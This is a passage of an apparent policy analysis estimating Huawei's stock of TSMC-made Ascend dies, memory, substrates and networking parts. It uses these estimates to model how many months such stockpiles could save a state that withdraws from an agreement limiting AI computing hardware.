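A rough calculation suggests that $500 million could have bought 2.9 million working dies. CSIS estimates that about 80 of these dies fit on a wafer. If TSMC charged $10,000 a wafer, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers holding 4 million dies, of which about 72 per cent would have had to work. CSIS puts the share of defect-free dies at only about 41.5 per cent when Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020. TSMC had several more years to improve the process before it made Sophgo's dies, and Huawei may also have accepted dies with minor defects,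 so 72 per cent is possible. A lower yield would bring the total closer to the officials' 2 million.

Each die cost Huawei about $170, based on SemiAnalysis's figures. The orders were a small fraction of TSMC's revenue, so their size alone would not have made them stand out.

### From dies to accelerators

Each Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million are enough for at most 1.45 million accelerators. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 per cent of 910Cs survived advanced packaging in early 2025. At that yield, the dies would produce about 1.1 million:

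2,900,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 ≈ 1,090,000

Huawei also put some of the dies into the older 910B, which uses only one. Patel, Nishball and Xie estimate that the stock was enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. Those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, so the estimate allows for no packaging losses.

| Dies and their use | Accelerators before packaging losses | Accelerators at 75% yield |
|---|---|---|
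| 2 million, all in 910Cs | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million, all in 910Cs | 1,450,000 | about 1,090,000 |
| 2.9 million, in both products | 800,000 910Bs and 1,050,000 910Cs | 600,000 910Bs and about 790,000 910Cs |

The last row applies the 910C's yield to the 910B. That yield is probably too low for the 910B, because a package with one processor die has fewer joints that can fail. The 75 per cent figure also describes only one product at one time. If yield rose to 85 per cent, the same 2.9 million dies would make about 1.23 million 910Cs, over 140,000 more than at 75 per cent.

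A million of these accelerators would still be less useful than a million of Nvidia's. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running a finished model, and that Ascend chips are unattractive for training. A chip investor in Beijing told the *Financial Times* that the bottleneck was no longer getting the chips but making them work together in a cluster. The stored dies shortened the wait for accelerators but did not shorten the start-up work that follows.

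### How the stock carried Huawei while SMIC expanded

Patel and colleagues call Huawei's stock of TSMC dies a "die bank" and say it sustained the company through 2024 and 2025. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, mostly 910Cs. At a 75 per cent packaging yield, those shipments would have required 2.6 to 3 million dies. The TSMC stock could therefore have supplied nearly all of Huawei's output for the two years, or about 70 per cent of it if the stock was only 2 million dies.

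SMIC contributed some dies, but its share was small at first. In April 2025 Patel, Nishball and Xie reported that every 910B and 910C acquired by TechInsights, the US government and others contained TSMC dies. Their report doesn't give the sample size, and products on sale contain dies made many months earlier. Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about June 2026.

SMIC would have needed a long time to replace the stock of 2.9 million dies. CSIS's sources put its output at 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month in early 2025, with only about 20 per cent of Ascend dies fully working, or 16 per wafer. If SMIC had produced nothing else, it could have made 320,000 good dies a month and replaced the stock in nine months. But it also had to make processors for Huawei's phones and serve other customers. If a quarter of its capacity had gone to Ascend, replacing the stock would have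 taken three years. The *Financial Times* reported a yield of about 40 per cent, which would halve these times, but CSIS's sources disputed it, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources might have counted partly defective dies.

While Huawei used up the TSMC dies, SMIC acquired more chipmaking tools. Its expansion had stalled because it lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers on the wafer. Two other Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought such tools before the controls tightened and left some of them unused. According to CSIS's sources, SMIC took over equipment from both firms and from a Huawei factory in Dongguan, in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. The same sources said that SMIC aimed to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. At 16 good dies per wafer, that would be 800,000 dies a month, although SMIC was unlikely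 to devote all that capacity to Ascend.

Patel and colleagues were similarly optimistic, expecting SMIC to have advanced capacity of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They also wrote that at most 20,000 wafers a month would yield "millions" of Ascend dies per month. That is impossible, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies, even if every die works. Millions per year would fit the other figures.

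By late 2025 memory had become the limiting input. Patel and colleagues forecast that a lack of memory would hold up dies for some 370,000 accelerators that year. They also gave a higher estimate of die production, in which SMIC alone would make dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. If SMIC managed that, the TSMC stock mattered mainly in 2024 and early 2025, and the later surplus of dies was even larger.

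Extra dies helped so little because the supply of memory was also limited. A 910C needs four memory stacks for each die, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies alone could have used 11.6 million of the 13 million stacks that China is thought to have obtained. That would have left little memory for any dies SMIC added.

In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC, according to Patel and colleagues. They take this as a sign that memory was scarcer than dies. They also believe that shell companies were still buying other TSMC chips for Huawei, which could also explain why Beijing did not ask for more access.

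### What carries over to a state under an agreement

Huawei was a company avoiding export controls. It had not promised to limit its computing power, and nobody was inspecting the foundry. TSMC made the dies openly, as an ordinary commercial order whose real customer was hidden. Paper checks on customers are easier to evade than inspectors who count wafers and follow the dies to the packaging plant. Even with no defects, 2.9 million dies would fill more than 36,000 wafers. An inspector who had seen that many large AI dies go to Sophgo could have asked to see the accelerators made from them. The MIRI draft calls for monitoring both the fabrication and packaging of logic dies, so a state under such an agreement would find Huawei's method much harder to copy.

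US regulators have tried to close the gap with stricter paperwork. A January 2025 rule required foundries to presume that advanced chips were controlled AI processors unless an exemption applied. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, though Moolenaar wrote that foundries had generally complied. A new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, keeps the presumption for most advanced logic chips unless an approved designer attests otherwise, and Chinese-owned designers can no longer rebut it without US approval, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). A similar presumption could be useful in a treaty because it would make the buyer of a suspicious die prove that it is harmless. It would still depend on honest attestations, which inspectors could check but foundries mostly cannot.

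A state with its own advanced fabs would not need an intermediary like Sophgo. It could divert dies from domestic production and order the staff to keep quiet, which Huawei could not do in Taiwan. But it would have to deceive monitors at a known factory rather than a supplier that profits from the sale. China was between these two positions in 2024 because it had its own foundry, but that foundry could not yet make enough good dies.

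The nine to 21 months that passed before TechInsights found the die are a poor guide to how quickly anyone would detect a treaty violation. Huawei was selling accelerators, so an outside firm could obtain one and open it. A government saving dies for a breakout would sell nothing made from them, so outsiders would have no product to open, and without inspections the stock might stay hidden until the government used it. Good inspections could reveal the violation within weeks of the first wafers going missing.

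The United States cut off Sophgo and investigated TSMC, but neither step recovered the dies Huawei already had. If a state's stockpile were discovered while an agreement was still in force, the other parties could demand that the state surrender or destroy the parts, and could treat a refusal as the start of a breakout. Early detection would therefore be more valuable than it was in the Huawei case. If the state had already withdrawn, the others, like the United States in late 2024, could stop new deliveries but not recover earlier ones.

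Huawei used the stock to keep producing while a weak domestic foundry expanded, and this part of the case applies most directly to a state leaving an agreement. Such a state might depend on its stock even more. CSIS notes that technicians raise yields by making wafers and learning from the results, which SMIC was free to do throughout 2024 and 2025. An agreement that restricted the production of AI dies would also restrict this learning. The state's fabs might then start with poor yields after withdrawal, and its stored dies would have to last longer.

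## Substrates and networking parts, with quantities, reported stocks and storage life

There is much less evidence of stockpiling for substrates and networking parts than for memory and dies. SemiAnalysis believes Huawei is storing networking equipment but gives no quantity. For substrates, an assessor has to reason from how factories make them and how long they last. A shortage of either part could still delay a cluster.

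### Why a substrate fits only one chip design

A silicon chip needs a substrate to connect its closely spaced contacts to those on the server's circuit board. According to the Polymer Innovation Blog, a substrate has a core reinforced with woven glass cloth and several layers of thin insulating film on each side. Copper wiring runs across the layers, and tiny drilled holes link them.

Every accelerator needs one substrate, which is usually lost if the package fails. At a packaging yield of 75 per cent, a state needs about 133,000 substrates to make 100,000 working accelerators.

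Storing finished substrates commits the state to one chip product. Toppan's *IC Packaging*, a Japanese manufacturer's product page, advertises customised substrates for chips with thousands of connections between die and board. Each substrate's copper pattern has to match the contacts above and below it, so a substrate made for Huawei's 910C would not suit a different accelerator. The state can use the substrate only while it also has matching dies and, because of generation lock, matching memory.

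A state that had not yet chosen its accelerator could store the materials for substrates instead of finished ones. The most important is build-up film, which is an insulator. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, claims more than 95 per cent of the world market for such films in high-performance chips, according to GII Research's *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film) Global Market Share*. Taiwan has overtaken Japan in making substrates, DIGITIMES reports. A state that is not among these suppliers could lose access to both the film and finished substrates when it withdrew from the agreement.

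*Polymers in Electronic Packaging* (Gotro, 2018) describes how the film becomes a substrate. The film maker coats a plastic carrier with a mixture of resin, hardener and filler, dries it and winds it onto rolls. A substrate factory presses the film onto a core with copper wiring, warms it to about 100 °C so that the resin flows into the gaps, and then hardens it at 180 °C. A laser drills the holes, and plating adds the next layer of wiring. Until the factory patterns the film, a roll can be used for any chip that uses that grade.

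Blank cores are just as generic. Panasonic's *Laminate R-151YE* (2024), for example, is a data sheet for an ordinary catalogue material. Glass cloth is one step earlier in production, since laminate makers soak it in resin and press it into cores.

The film takes up little space. If each substrate is 80 millimetres square and has four layers of film on each side, the 133,000 substrates would contain about 6,800 square metres of film. Film and carrier together are at most about 0.15 millimetres thick, so the rolls would fill roughly one cubic metre. Large accelerators may need twice as many layers, and factories lose some film to trimming and rejects, but even five cubic metres would fit in a small cold store.

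A state that stockpiles film would still have to make its substrates after withdrawing. The factory repeats the pressing, hardening, drilling and plating for each pair of layers, which usually takes weeks. A stock of film therefore mainly helps a state that has a capable substrate factory and fears losing its film supplier.

### How long substrates and their materials keep

Moisture and oxidation limit how long a factory can store a substrate. *Standard for Printed Board Handling and Storage* (2020), from the electronics trade association IPC, explains that absorbed moisture expands in the heat of soldering and can split a circuit board's layers apart. It recommends sealing boards in a metallised bag with a drying agent and a card that changes colour if the humidity rises.

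The copper contacts oxidize, so manufacturers cover them with a finish that will still take solder months later. Sources disagree about how long the common nickel-gold finish lasts. Ledain, in a paper on circuit boards, gives a maximum of 12 months under IPC's recommendations, while *Understanding How Solder and Coatings Impact PCB Shelf Life*, a guide from the board manufacturer Epec, gives only six months. Epec adds that the figure depends on storage conditions, the grade of material and the company that applies the finish.

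RayPCB's *What Is the Shelf Life of Doosan Prepregs?* gives a shelf life of three to six months, under good conditions, for glass cloth already coated with resin. This is a board supplier's blog, so it is weaker evidence than a manufacturer's data sheet. DatasheetQ's *Storage Condition*, an extract from a component data sheet, gives 12 months for finished chips in a sealed bag.

| Stored item | Conditions | Storage life |
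|---|---|---|
| Circuit board, nickel-gold finish | Dry packaging | 6 months (Epec) or 12 (Ledain) |
| Circuit board, chemical tin finish | Dry packaging | 6 months (Ledain) |
| Circuit board, organic coating | Dry packaging | Typically 6 months, 3 to 12 by grade (Epec) |
| Resin-coated glass cloth | Cold and dry | 3 to 6 months (RayPCB) |
| Finished chip, not yet soldered | Sealed bag, below 40 °C and 90% humidity | 12 months, then 168 hours once open (DatasheetQ) |

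The first three rows are storage limits for circuit boards. Chip substrates use some of the same finishes, but their contacts are finer and may tolerate less oxidation. Substrates now have a separate industry standard, IPC-6921, which covers surface finish among other things (EMSNow, *New IPC-6921 Standard Sets Requirements and Acceptance Criteria for Organic IC Substrates*). An inspector at a packaging plant should ask what storage limit the plant's substrate supplier sets.

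Substrates can still be used after their storage life ends, but more packages may fail. If old substrates lowered the packaging yield from 75 to 70 per cent, a state would have to start about 9,500 more packages to get 100,000 working accelerators. For the 910C, the extra packages would use 19,000 dies and 76,000 stacks of memory, which are much harder to replace than substrates. Baking the substrates can remove moisture, but IPC warned in *Printed Board Standard Covers Handling, Packaging, Storage* that baking oxidises boards and makes them harder to solder.

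A plant that is still making accelerators can keep its stock of substrates fresh by using the oldest first and replacing them with new ones. The largest stock it can keep fresh this way is its monthly use multiplied by the storage life in months. For example, a plant that packages 10,000 accelerators a month could hold 120,000 substrates without any of them passing 12 months. If an agreement stopped production, the state could not rotate its stock this way, and all of its substrates would keep aging.

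Build-up film probably keeps for months rather than years. Gotro notes that it already contains both resin and hardener, and that it lasts at room temperature only because the two need high temperatures to start reacting. Ajinomoto's brochure, *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021), lists the film's electrical and thermal properties but no storage limit, so the three to six months for resin-coated cloth is only a rough guide. Plain glass cloth and fully hardened cores have no unreacted resin to spoil and should last much longer. Build-up film, which comes almost entirely from one supplier, is probably also the ingredient that spoils soonest.

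### The parts in a CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators into one system that fills 16 racks. It is a useful case because Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe its layout in enough detail to count the chips. Most of them work at Huawei, so they know the hardware but also have an interest in presenting it well.

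The accelerators communicate over two main networks. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a system and lets them use each other's memory directly. The scale-out network connects systems to one another and usually carries much less traffic.

The system has 48 servers, each with eight accelerators, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. That makes 336 switch chips inside the servers. Another 112 in four separate racks connect the servers to one another, for a total of 448.

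The networks also need optical transceivers, small plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues count 6,912 of them, each carrying 400 gigabits per second. *Can Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia's GB200?*, an online digest from Architects' Tech Alliance, assigns 5,376 to the scale-up network and 1,536 to the scale-out network.

Huawei's own layout supports the larger number. Each of the 336 switch chips in the servers has 16 links to the separate switch racks, for a total of 5,376 links. A link has two ends, so 5,376 transceivers are enough if each one serves two links. The reported speeds are consistent with that sharing. Architects' Tech Alliance gives each accelerator 2.8 terabits per second, or 22.4 terabits per second per server. Divided among a server's 112 links, that is 200 gigabits per second per link, half a transceiver's capacity.

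Two errors in published accounts could mislead an assessor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the same number of transceivers but lists them at 800 gigabits. This is probably a mistake, because the article credits SemiAnalysis, and heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* also gives 400. Architects' Tech Alliance writes that the scale-up network uses "16 800 modular switches", which would be about 44 for every accelerator. This is almost certainly a garbled reference to Huawei's CloudEngine 16800 switch.

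### Scaling the count to 100,000 accelerators

A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would take 261 complete systems, with 224 accelerators to spare.

| Part | One system | Per accelerator | 261 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 1 | 100,224 |
| Server processors | 192 | 0.5 | 50,112 |
| Scale-up switch chips | 448 | 1.17 | 116,928 |
| Scale-up transceivers | 5,376 | 14 | 1,403,136 |
| Scale-out transceivers | 1,536 | 4 | 400,896 |

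Architects' Tech Alliance lists transceivers at under $200 each, so 1.8 million would cost less than $361 million. The switch chips and server processors would also need 167,000 substrates, more than the accelerators need, but a state that bought these switch chips and processors finished would get the substrates with them.

These totals assume that the state builds complete systems of 384 accelerators and keeps no spares. They exclude the scale-out switches that connect the systems to one another. They also depend heavily on Huawei's decision to use optical links throughout. A design that kept its fastest links inside one rack could use copper cables for them and might need only the four scale-out transceivers per accelerator.

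A larger system does not necessarily need more switches per accelerator. Zuo and colleagues calculate that systems of 192, 288 and 384 accelerators all need the same number of second-tier switches per accelerator, because each size uses every switch port. A system of 256 leaves some ports unused, so it needs about 12 per cent more second-tier switches per accelerator. This holds only while two tiers of switches are enough.

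The scale-out network depends more on the size of the whole cluster. Architects' Tech Alliance describes switches with 768 ports, half of them facing the accelerators and half facing a second tier. If the second tier uses the same kind of switch, it can connect 768 of the lower ones, enough for almost 295,000 accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 would need about 261 switches in the lower tier and 131 in the upper.

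With smaller switches, the state might need a third tier. Each added tier adds one link per accelerator, with a transceiver at each end, so a third tier would require another 200,000 transceivers. The state could also save 100,000 transceivers by installing only half of the links between the lower and upper tiers, but this would slow down traffic between systems.

Zuo and colleagues suggest that the second choice might have little downside, because most heavy traffic stays inside one system. They propose that future versions drop the separate scale-out network and send its traffic over the data centre's ordinary network, but they do not test this on a training run across 100,000 accelerators.

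Spares would increase the number of transceivers further. Patel and colleagues write that Nvidia abandoned a similar 256-processor system, announced in 2022, partly because its many transceivers and two tiers of network made it unreliable. A reserve of five per cent, chosen only for illustration, would add 90,000 transceivers.

### SemiAnalysis's claim about stored networking equipment

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's scale-up switch chips to fill orders from shell companies, and that Huawei was stockpiling the equipment. They also believed TSMC had made Huawei's server processors, using a 5-nanometre process more advanced than the one used for the Ascend dies.

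Patel and colleagues support this by citing the Sophgo case as a precedent. They also suggest a motive, which is that every switch chip made in Taiwan leaves more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend dies. The CloudMatrix count makes this motive plausible. Each accelerator uses two Ascend dies and, on average, 1.17 scale-up switch chips. If a switch chip were as large as an Ascend die and had the same yield, SMIC would need 58 per cent more wafers to make both than to make the Ascend dies alone. Switch chips are probably smaller, so SMIC would need fewer extra wafers than this, but the number would still matter to a foundry with poor yields.

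Neither argument shows that a stock exists. Patel and colleagues do not give a number of switches, a location or a teardown of a switch chip. Five months earlier, they listed domestic networking production among China's strengths. The two views are compatible if Chinese factories assemble the equipment around foreign chips, but the earlier statement does not support the later one.

The companies' public statements do not settle whether SemiAnalysis's claim is true. Huawei staff declined to discuss the CloudMatrix 384 at a trade fair in July 2025, and a spokesperson did not answer questions, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei launches CloudMatrix 384 AI System to rival Nvidia's most advanced AI* (2025). This was two months before SemiAnalysis published the claim, so Huawei was neither confirming nor denying it. TSMC has said generally that it no longer supplies Huawei, but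 that does not rule out chips reaching Huawei through a customer.

A teardown of a CloudMatrix switch could show which foundry made its chips, as TechInsights' teardown did for the Ascend 910B, but not how many more Huawei has in storage. The orders would also be easy to overlook because they would be small. If 80 chips fit on a wafer, as with Ascend dies, the 117,000 switch chips for a 100,000-accelerator cluster would fill fewer than 1,500 wafers before allowing for defects. Sophgo's orders filled more than 36,000 wafers. An assessor should treat the claim as a lead to check and add nothing to Huawei's known stocks because of it.

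### Interchangeable parts and parts tied to one system

The scale-out network is the easiest to supply from elsewhere. Zuo and colleagues write that it runs on Ethernet, the standard most data centres use, with an added protocol that lets accelerators exchange data without involving the server's processors. Many companies make suitable equipment. SemiAnalysis' *AI Networking Model*, a commercial market database, covers 11 suppliers of switches and switch chips and 13 of optical modules, including Chinese firms such as Zhongji Innolight and Accelink.

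Most transceivers are interchangeable too. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, attribute the continued dominance of plug-in modules partly to common standards, which let buyers mix suppliers. The CloudMatrix 384 uses linear pluggable optics, which are somewhat less flexible. These modules lack the chip that cleans up the signal in an ordinary transceiver, so the equipment at either end does this instead. That saves power and money, but engineers have to check that the module works with the particular switch.

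The scale-up switch chips use Huawei's own protocol, the Unified Bus, so ordinary Ethernet switches cannot replace them. The server processors in the CloudMatrix 384 also connect through the Unified Bus, so Huawei could not fit another company's processors without redesigning the server. A state that stored these parts would tie its future cluster to one family of accelerators, much as it would by storing finished substrates.

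### What a cluster loses with slower parts

A state without the 112 switch chips in the separate racks could still build a working cluster. The seven switch chips inside each server would connect its eight accelerators at full speed, and the Ethernet network would connect the servers. Each accelerator would then have 400 gigabits per second for traffic outside its server, one-seventh of the 2.8 terabits per second it would have with the 112 chips.

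AI clusters normally have faster links inside each server than between servers. Zuo and colleagues describe how DeepSeek runs its models on Nvidia H800 servers with fast links inside each server and 400-gigabit links between them. The slower links between servers make some methods of dividing a model across them impractical, particularly those that exchange small amounts of data very frequently. Engineers can keep that traffic inside each server and use the slower links for methods that communicate less.

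A simple formula gives a sense of the cost. Let *f* be the share of each training step that the accelerators spend waiting for the network, and let *s* be how many times slower the new network is. The time for a step, relative to the original, is:

relative time = (1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*

If accelerators normally spend 10 per cent of their time waiting for the network, halving its speed makes each step take 1.1 times as long. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators then does the work of about 91,000. At one-seventh of the normal network speed, each step takes 1.6 times as long, and the cluster does the work of 62,500.

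| Share of time spent waiting at full speed | Effective accelerators at half speed | Effective accelerators at one-seventh speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,000 | 77,000 |
| 10% | 91,000 | 62,500 |
| 30% | 77,000 | 36,000 |

The shares are illustrative, and Zuo and colleagues tested finished models rather than training. The formula also assumes that nobody adapts the software. Engineers who reorganised the work for the slower network would recover some of the loss, but reorganising it would take time. A state in a hurry may find a cluster that starts on schedule at 60 or 90 per cent of its potential more useful than a better one that starts months later.

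Old networking parts keep much of their value if they have the right connectors and protocols. Ethernet switches can usually run their ports at lower speeds to match older equipment. Twice as many 200-gigabit transceivers can replace a set of 400-gigabit ones if the switches have enough ports.

Physical ageing should not be a serious obstacle either. The 12-month limit for finished chips is meant to prevent moisture damage during soldering, and according to DatasheetQ's extract, a factory can bake a chip for 12 hours at 125 °C if the limit has passed. IEC's *Electronic components* (2018) is an international standard for storing components longer than 12 months. Companies use such long-term storage to keep spare chips for discontinued products. A state could avoid the soldering problem by storing complete switches and transceivers, which only need plugging in.

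### Which parts are worth storing

| Part | Easy to store? | Does it keep? | Would its absence delay a cluster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished substrates | Yes, but for one design only | About 6 to 12 months by circuit-board limits | Yes, completely, unless a domestic factory can make them |
| Build-up film | Yes, in very little space | Probably months | Yes, if the state makes substrates and loses its supplier |
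| Glass cloth and blank cores | Yes | Probably years | Yes, if the state has no domestic source |
| Scale-up switch chips | Yes, but for one system only | Years with proper storage | Partly: those inside servers are essential to this design, the others improve speed |
| Server processors | Yes | Years with proper storage | Yes, unless the state redesigns its servers for another type |
| Transceivers and fibre cables | Yes, though in very large numbers | Probably years | Only if makers at home or abroad cannot meet the demand |
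| Ethernet switches | Yes | Years as finished equipment | Probably briefly, since older models can stand in |

A state with China's industries would gain least from storing transceivers, because its own companies could keep making them after withdrawal. It would gain more from storing scale-up switch chips and server processors, especially if its foundries were already struggling to make enough accelerator dies. Production would stop entirely without substrates, but a stock large enough to matter would be awkward to keep, because it would have to match the chosen accelerator and be regularly used and replaced with fresh substrates until the state left the agreement.

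## Working out how many months a stockpile saves

A stockpile saves time only if the cluster would otherwise have had to wait for the stored part. An assessor can calculate the saving by working out when every input would be ready, with and without the stockpile, and comparing the two finishing dates. Changing one assumption about packaging can reduce the saving from several months to zero.

### The formula

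The calculation begins with the number of working accelerators the state wants. Dividing this by the packaging yield gives the number of packages it must start:

*P* = *N* ÷ *y*

For each input, the assessor multiplies *P* by the amount one package needs, subtracts the stock, divides by the monthly flow and adds the wait for the first delivery:

*T*ᵢ = *L*ᵢ + (*a*ᵢ × *P* − *S*ᵢ) ÷ *F*ᵢ

If the stock covers the whole need, *T*ᵢ is zero. The limiting input sets the date for the cluster:

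*T* = the largest *T*ᵢ

months saved = *T* without the stock − *T* with the stock

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Working accelerators in the cluster | 100,000 |
| *y* | Packaging yield | 0.75 |
| *P* | Packages the state must start | 133,333 |
| *a*ᵢ | Units of input *i* in one package | 2 dies, 8 HBM stacks |
| *S*ᵢ | Units of input *i* in stock | None, then all the memory |
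| *F*ᵢ | Units of input *i* arriving each month | 150,000 dies, 166,667 stacks |
| *L*ᵢ | Months until the first delivery of input *i* | 0 at first |
| *T*ᵢ | Months until the state has enough of input *i* | Calculated |
| *T* | Months until the last input is ready | Calculated |

Packaging is also an input. Each package needs one start, the flow is the number of packages the plants can start each month, and the lead time is the wait for the first complete set of parts. Networking parts are connected to the accelerators after packaging, so failed packages don't use up any of them, and *N* replaces *P* for these parts.

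The formula assumes that packaging plants work while parts are still arriving, and that each flow is steady.

### A cluster of 100,000 accelerators

The figures in this example are illustrative. The state wants 100,000 accelerators like Huawei's 910C, and its packaging yield is 75 per cent, as industry sources reported for the 910C. It must therefore start about 133,000 packages, which need 267,000 dies and 1.07 million HBM stacks. It receives 2 million stacks a year, the lower of the two forecasts for Chinese production in 2026. Its fabs supply 150,000 good dies a month, and every lead time is zero.

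At these rates the memory takes 6.4 months to arrive and the dies take 1.8. The value of a memory stock then depends on packaging:

| | 50,000 package starts a month | 20,000 package starts a month |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, without a stock | 6.4 months | 6.4 months |
| Dies | 1.8 months | 1.8 months |
| Packaging | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |
| All inputs ready, without a stock | 6.4 months | 6.7 months |
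| All inputs ready, with a full memory stock | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |
| **Saved** | **3.7 months** | **0** |

A stockpile of more than a million memory stacks saves no time for the state with the slower packaging line, because new memory arrives slightly faster than the line can use it. A memory stockpile saves time only if the line runs above about 20,800 starts a month, which is the monthly flow of new stacks divided by eight. The saving then grows with the line's rate until 75,000 starts a month, when dies become the limiting input and the saving levels off at 4.6 months.

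### Adding lead times

Lead times are close to zero if the state's fabs are already making the parts when it withdraws. If the agreement had stopped production, the fabs would have to start again with blank wafers. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator that uses it. Suppose the first new stacks and dies both take four of those months and packaging takes the fifth. The last batch needs that month of packaging no matter what the state has stored, so the month does not affect the saving and the table leaves it out.

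| Stock held at withdrawal | Months at 50,000 starts | Saved | Months at 20,000 starts | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | – | 10.7 | – |
| All the dies | 10.4 | 0 | 10.7 | 0 |
| All the memory | 6.7 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 0 |
| All the dies and memory | 2.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |

A memory stock alone saves the same 3.7 months as before, because the packaging line still sits idle for four months waiting for dies. With both memory and dies in stock, the line can start at once. Even the state with the slow line now saves four months, although its stocks saved nothing when lead times were zero. That state would only need to store enough for the first four months of packaging, about 640,000 stacks and 160,000 dies, to keep the line running until new parts arrived.

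Lead times matter even more when production is growing, because this month's accelerators contain memory from wafers started when the factory was smaller. Epoch AI combined its five-month lag with the assumption that published figures for Chinese memory capacity describe the end of each year, not the average. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of the accelerators Huawei could make with domestic HBM in 2026 by three quarters. An assessor who divided a year-end capacity figure by 12 and ignored the lag would overestimate the monthly flow of memory and therefore undervalue the stockpile.

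Lead times are longest when a state loses its foreign supplier and has no factory of its own. If domestic memory production took a year to start and then supplied the same 2 million stacks a year, the cluster would take 18.4 months without a stockpile. With a full stockpile of memory and dies already arriving, it would take 2.7 months.

### Changing the yield, the cluster and the stock

The next table returns to zero lead times and 50,000 package starts a month, and changes one assumption at a time.

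| Change from the example | Months without a stock | Months with the stock | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Packaging yield of 60% | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 5.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| Cluster of 50,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Cluster of 300,000 | 19.2 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Four stacks per accelerator | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Stock covers a quarter of the memory | 6.4 | 4.8 | 1.6 |
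| Stock covers half of the memory | 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Poor yields make a stock more valuable, because every failed package wastes eight stacks that the state would have to wait for without a stock. They also make the stock more expensive, because covering the whole need takes 1.33 million stacks at a 60 per cent yield, compared with 890,000 at 90 per cent. At the 80 per cent yield that Epoch AI assumes for Huawei's 910 series, the stock saves 3.5 months.

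The accelerator's design matters more than the yield. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's 950DT uses four memory stacks and the 910C uses eight. A state building 100,000 accelerators with four stacks each would need half as much memory as with eight, and stockpiling all of it would save only two weeks.

A stockpile half the full size saves most of the time that a full one does. New memory keeps arriving while the packaging line works, adding 444,000 stacks in 2.7 months. The state therefore needs only 622,000 stacks in storage to save the full 3.7 months. A larger stockpile would help it build accelerators beyond the first 100,000, but would not get those 100,000 built any sooner.

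As long as the stored part is still the limiting input, a quick estimate of the time saved is the stock divided by the monthly flow. At a flow of 166,667 stacks a month, a stock of 500,000 saves three months, whether the state wants 100,000 accelerators or 300,000.

By the same shortcut, a stock saves less time as domestic production grows. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will put 30,000 wafers a month into HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If stack output grew in proportion, the 1.07 million stacks in the example would equal 1.9 months of production instead of 6.4. Packaging would then take longer than waiting for new memory, so the stock would save no time.

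The formula gives only the date when the whole cluster is ready, so it can understate what a partial stock achieves. The state that must wait a year for domestic memory, and has stored half the memory it needs, would complete its cluster of 100,000 accelerators after 15.2 months, only 3.2 months sooner than with no stock. But it would have 50,000 accelerators within six weeks. An assessor should run the calculation for the smallest cluster that would be dangerous as well as for the one the state is thought to want.

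### A burst, then a return to the flow

A stockpile raises output only until it runs out. With 50,000 starts a month and a 75 per cent yield, the state in the example makes 37,500 working accelerators a month while its stored memory lasts. The packaging line uses 400,000 stacks a month, of which 166,667 are new and the rest come from the stockpile, so the 1.07 million stacks in store last 4.6 months. Output then falls to the 15,600 accelerators a month that new memory can support.

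| Months after withdrawal | Accelerators without a stock | Accelerators with the stock | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 42,000 | 100,000 | 2.4 |
| 4.6 | 71,000 | 171,000 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 187,500 | 287,500 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 375,000 | 475,000 | 1.3 |

The stock adds 100,000 accelerators in the first 4.6 months and none after that. If the other parties worry mainly about what a state could do in its first few months outside the agreement, the stock is a serious problem. Over two years, the size of the state's memory factories matters far more.

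The packaging line limits how fast the burst can go, so a larger stock makes it last longer but doesn't speed it up. At 50,000 starts a month, China's 13 million stacks would have supplied the line for more than two and a half years even if no new memory had arrived.

China used its real stockpile slowly. Epoch AI assumes Huawei received 80 per cent of it, or 10.4 million memory stacks, and used about 7.6 million in late 2024 and 2025 to make 300,000 910B accelerators and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI expects Chinese output to fall after that to what domestic memory and smuggling can support, except for accelerators that use slower memory.

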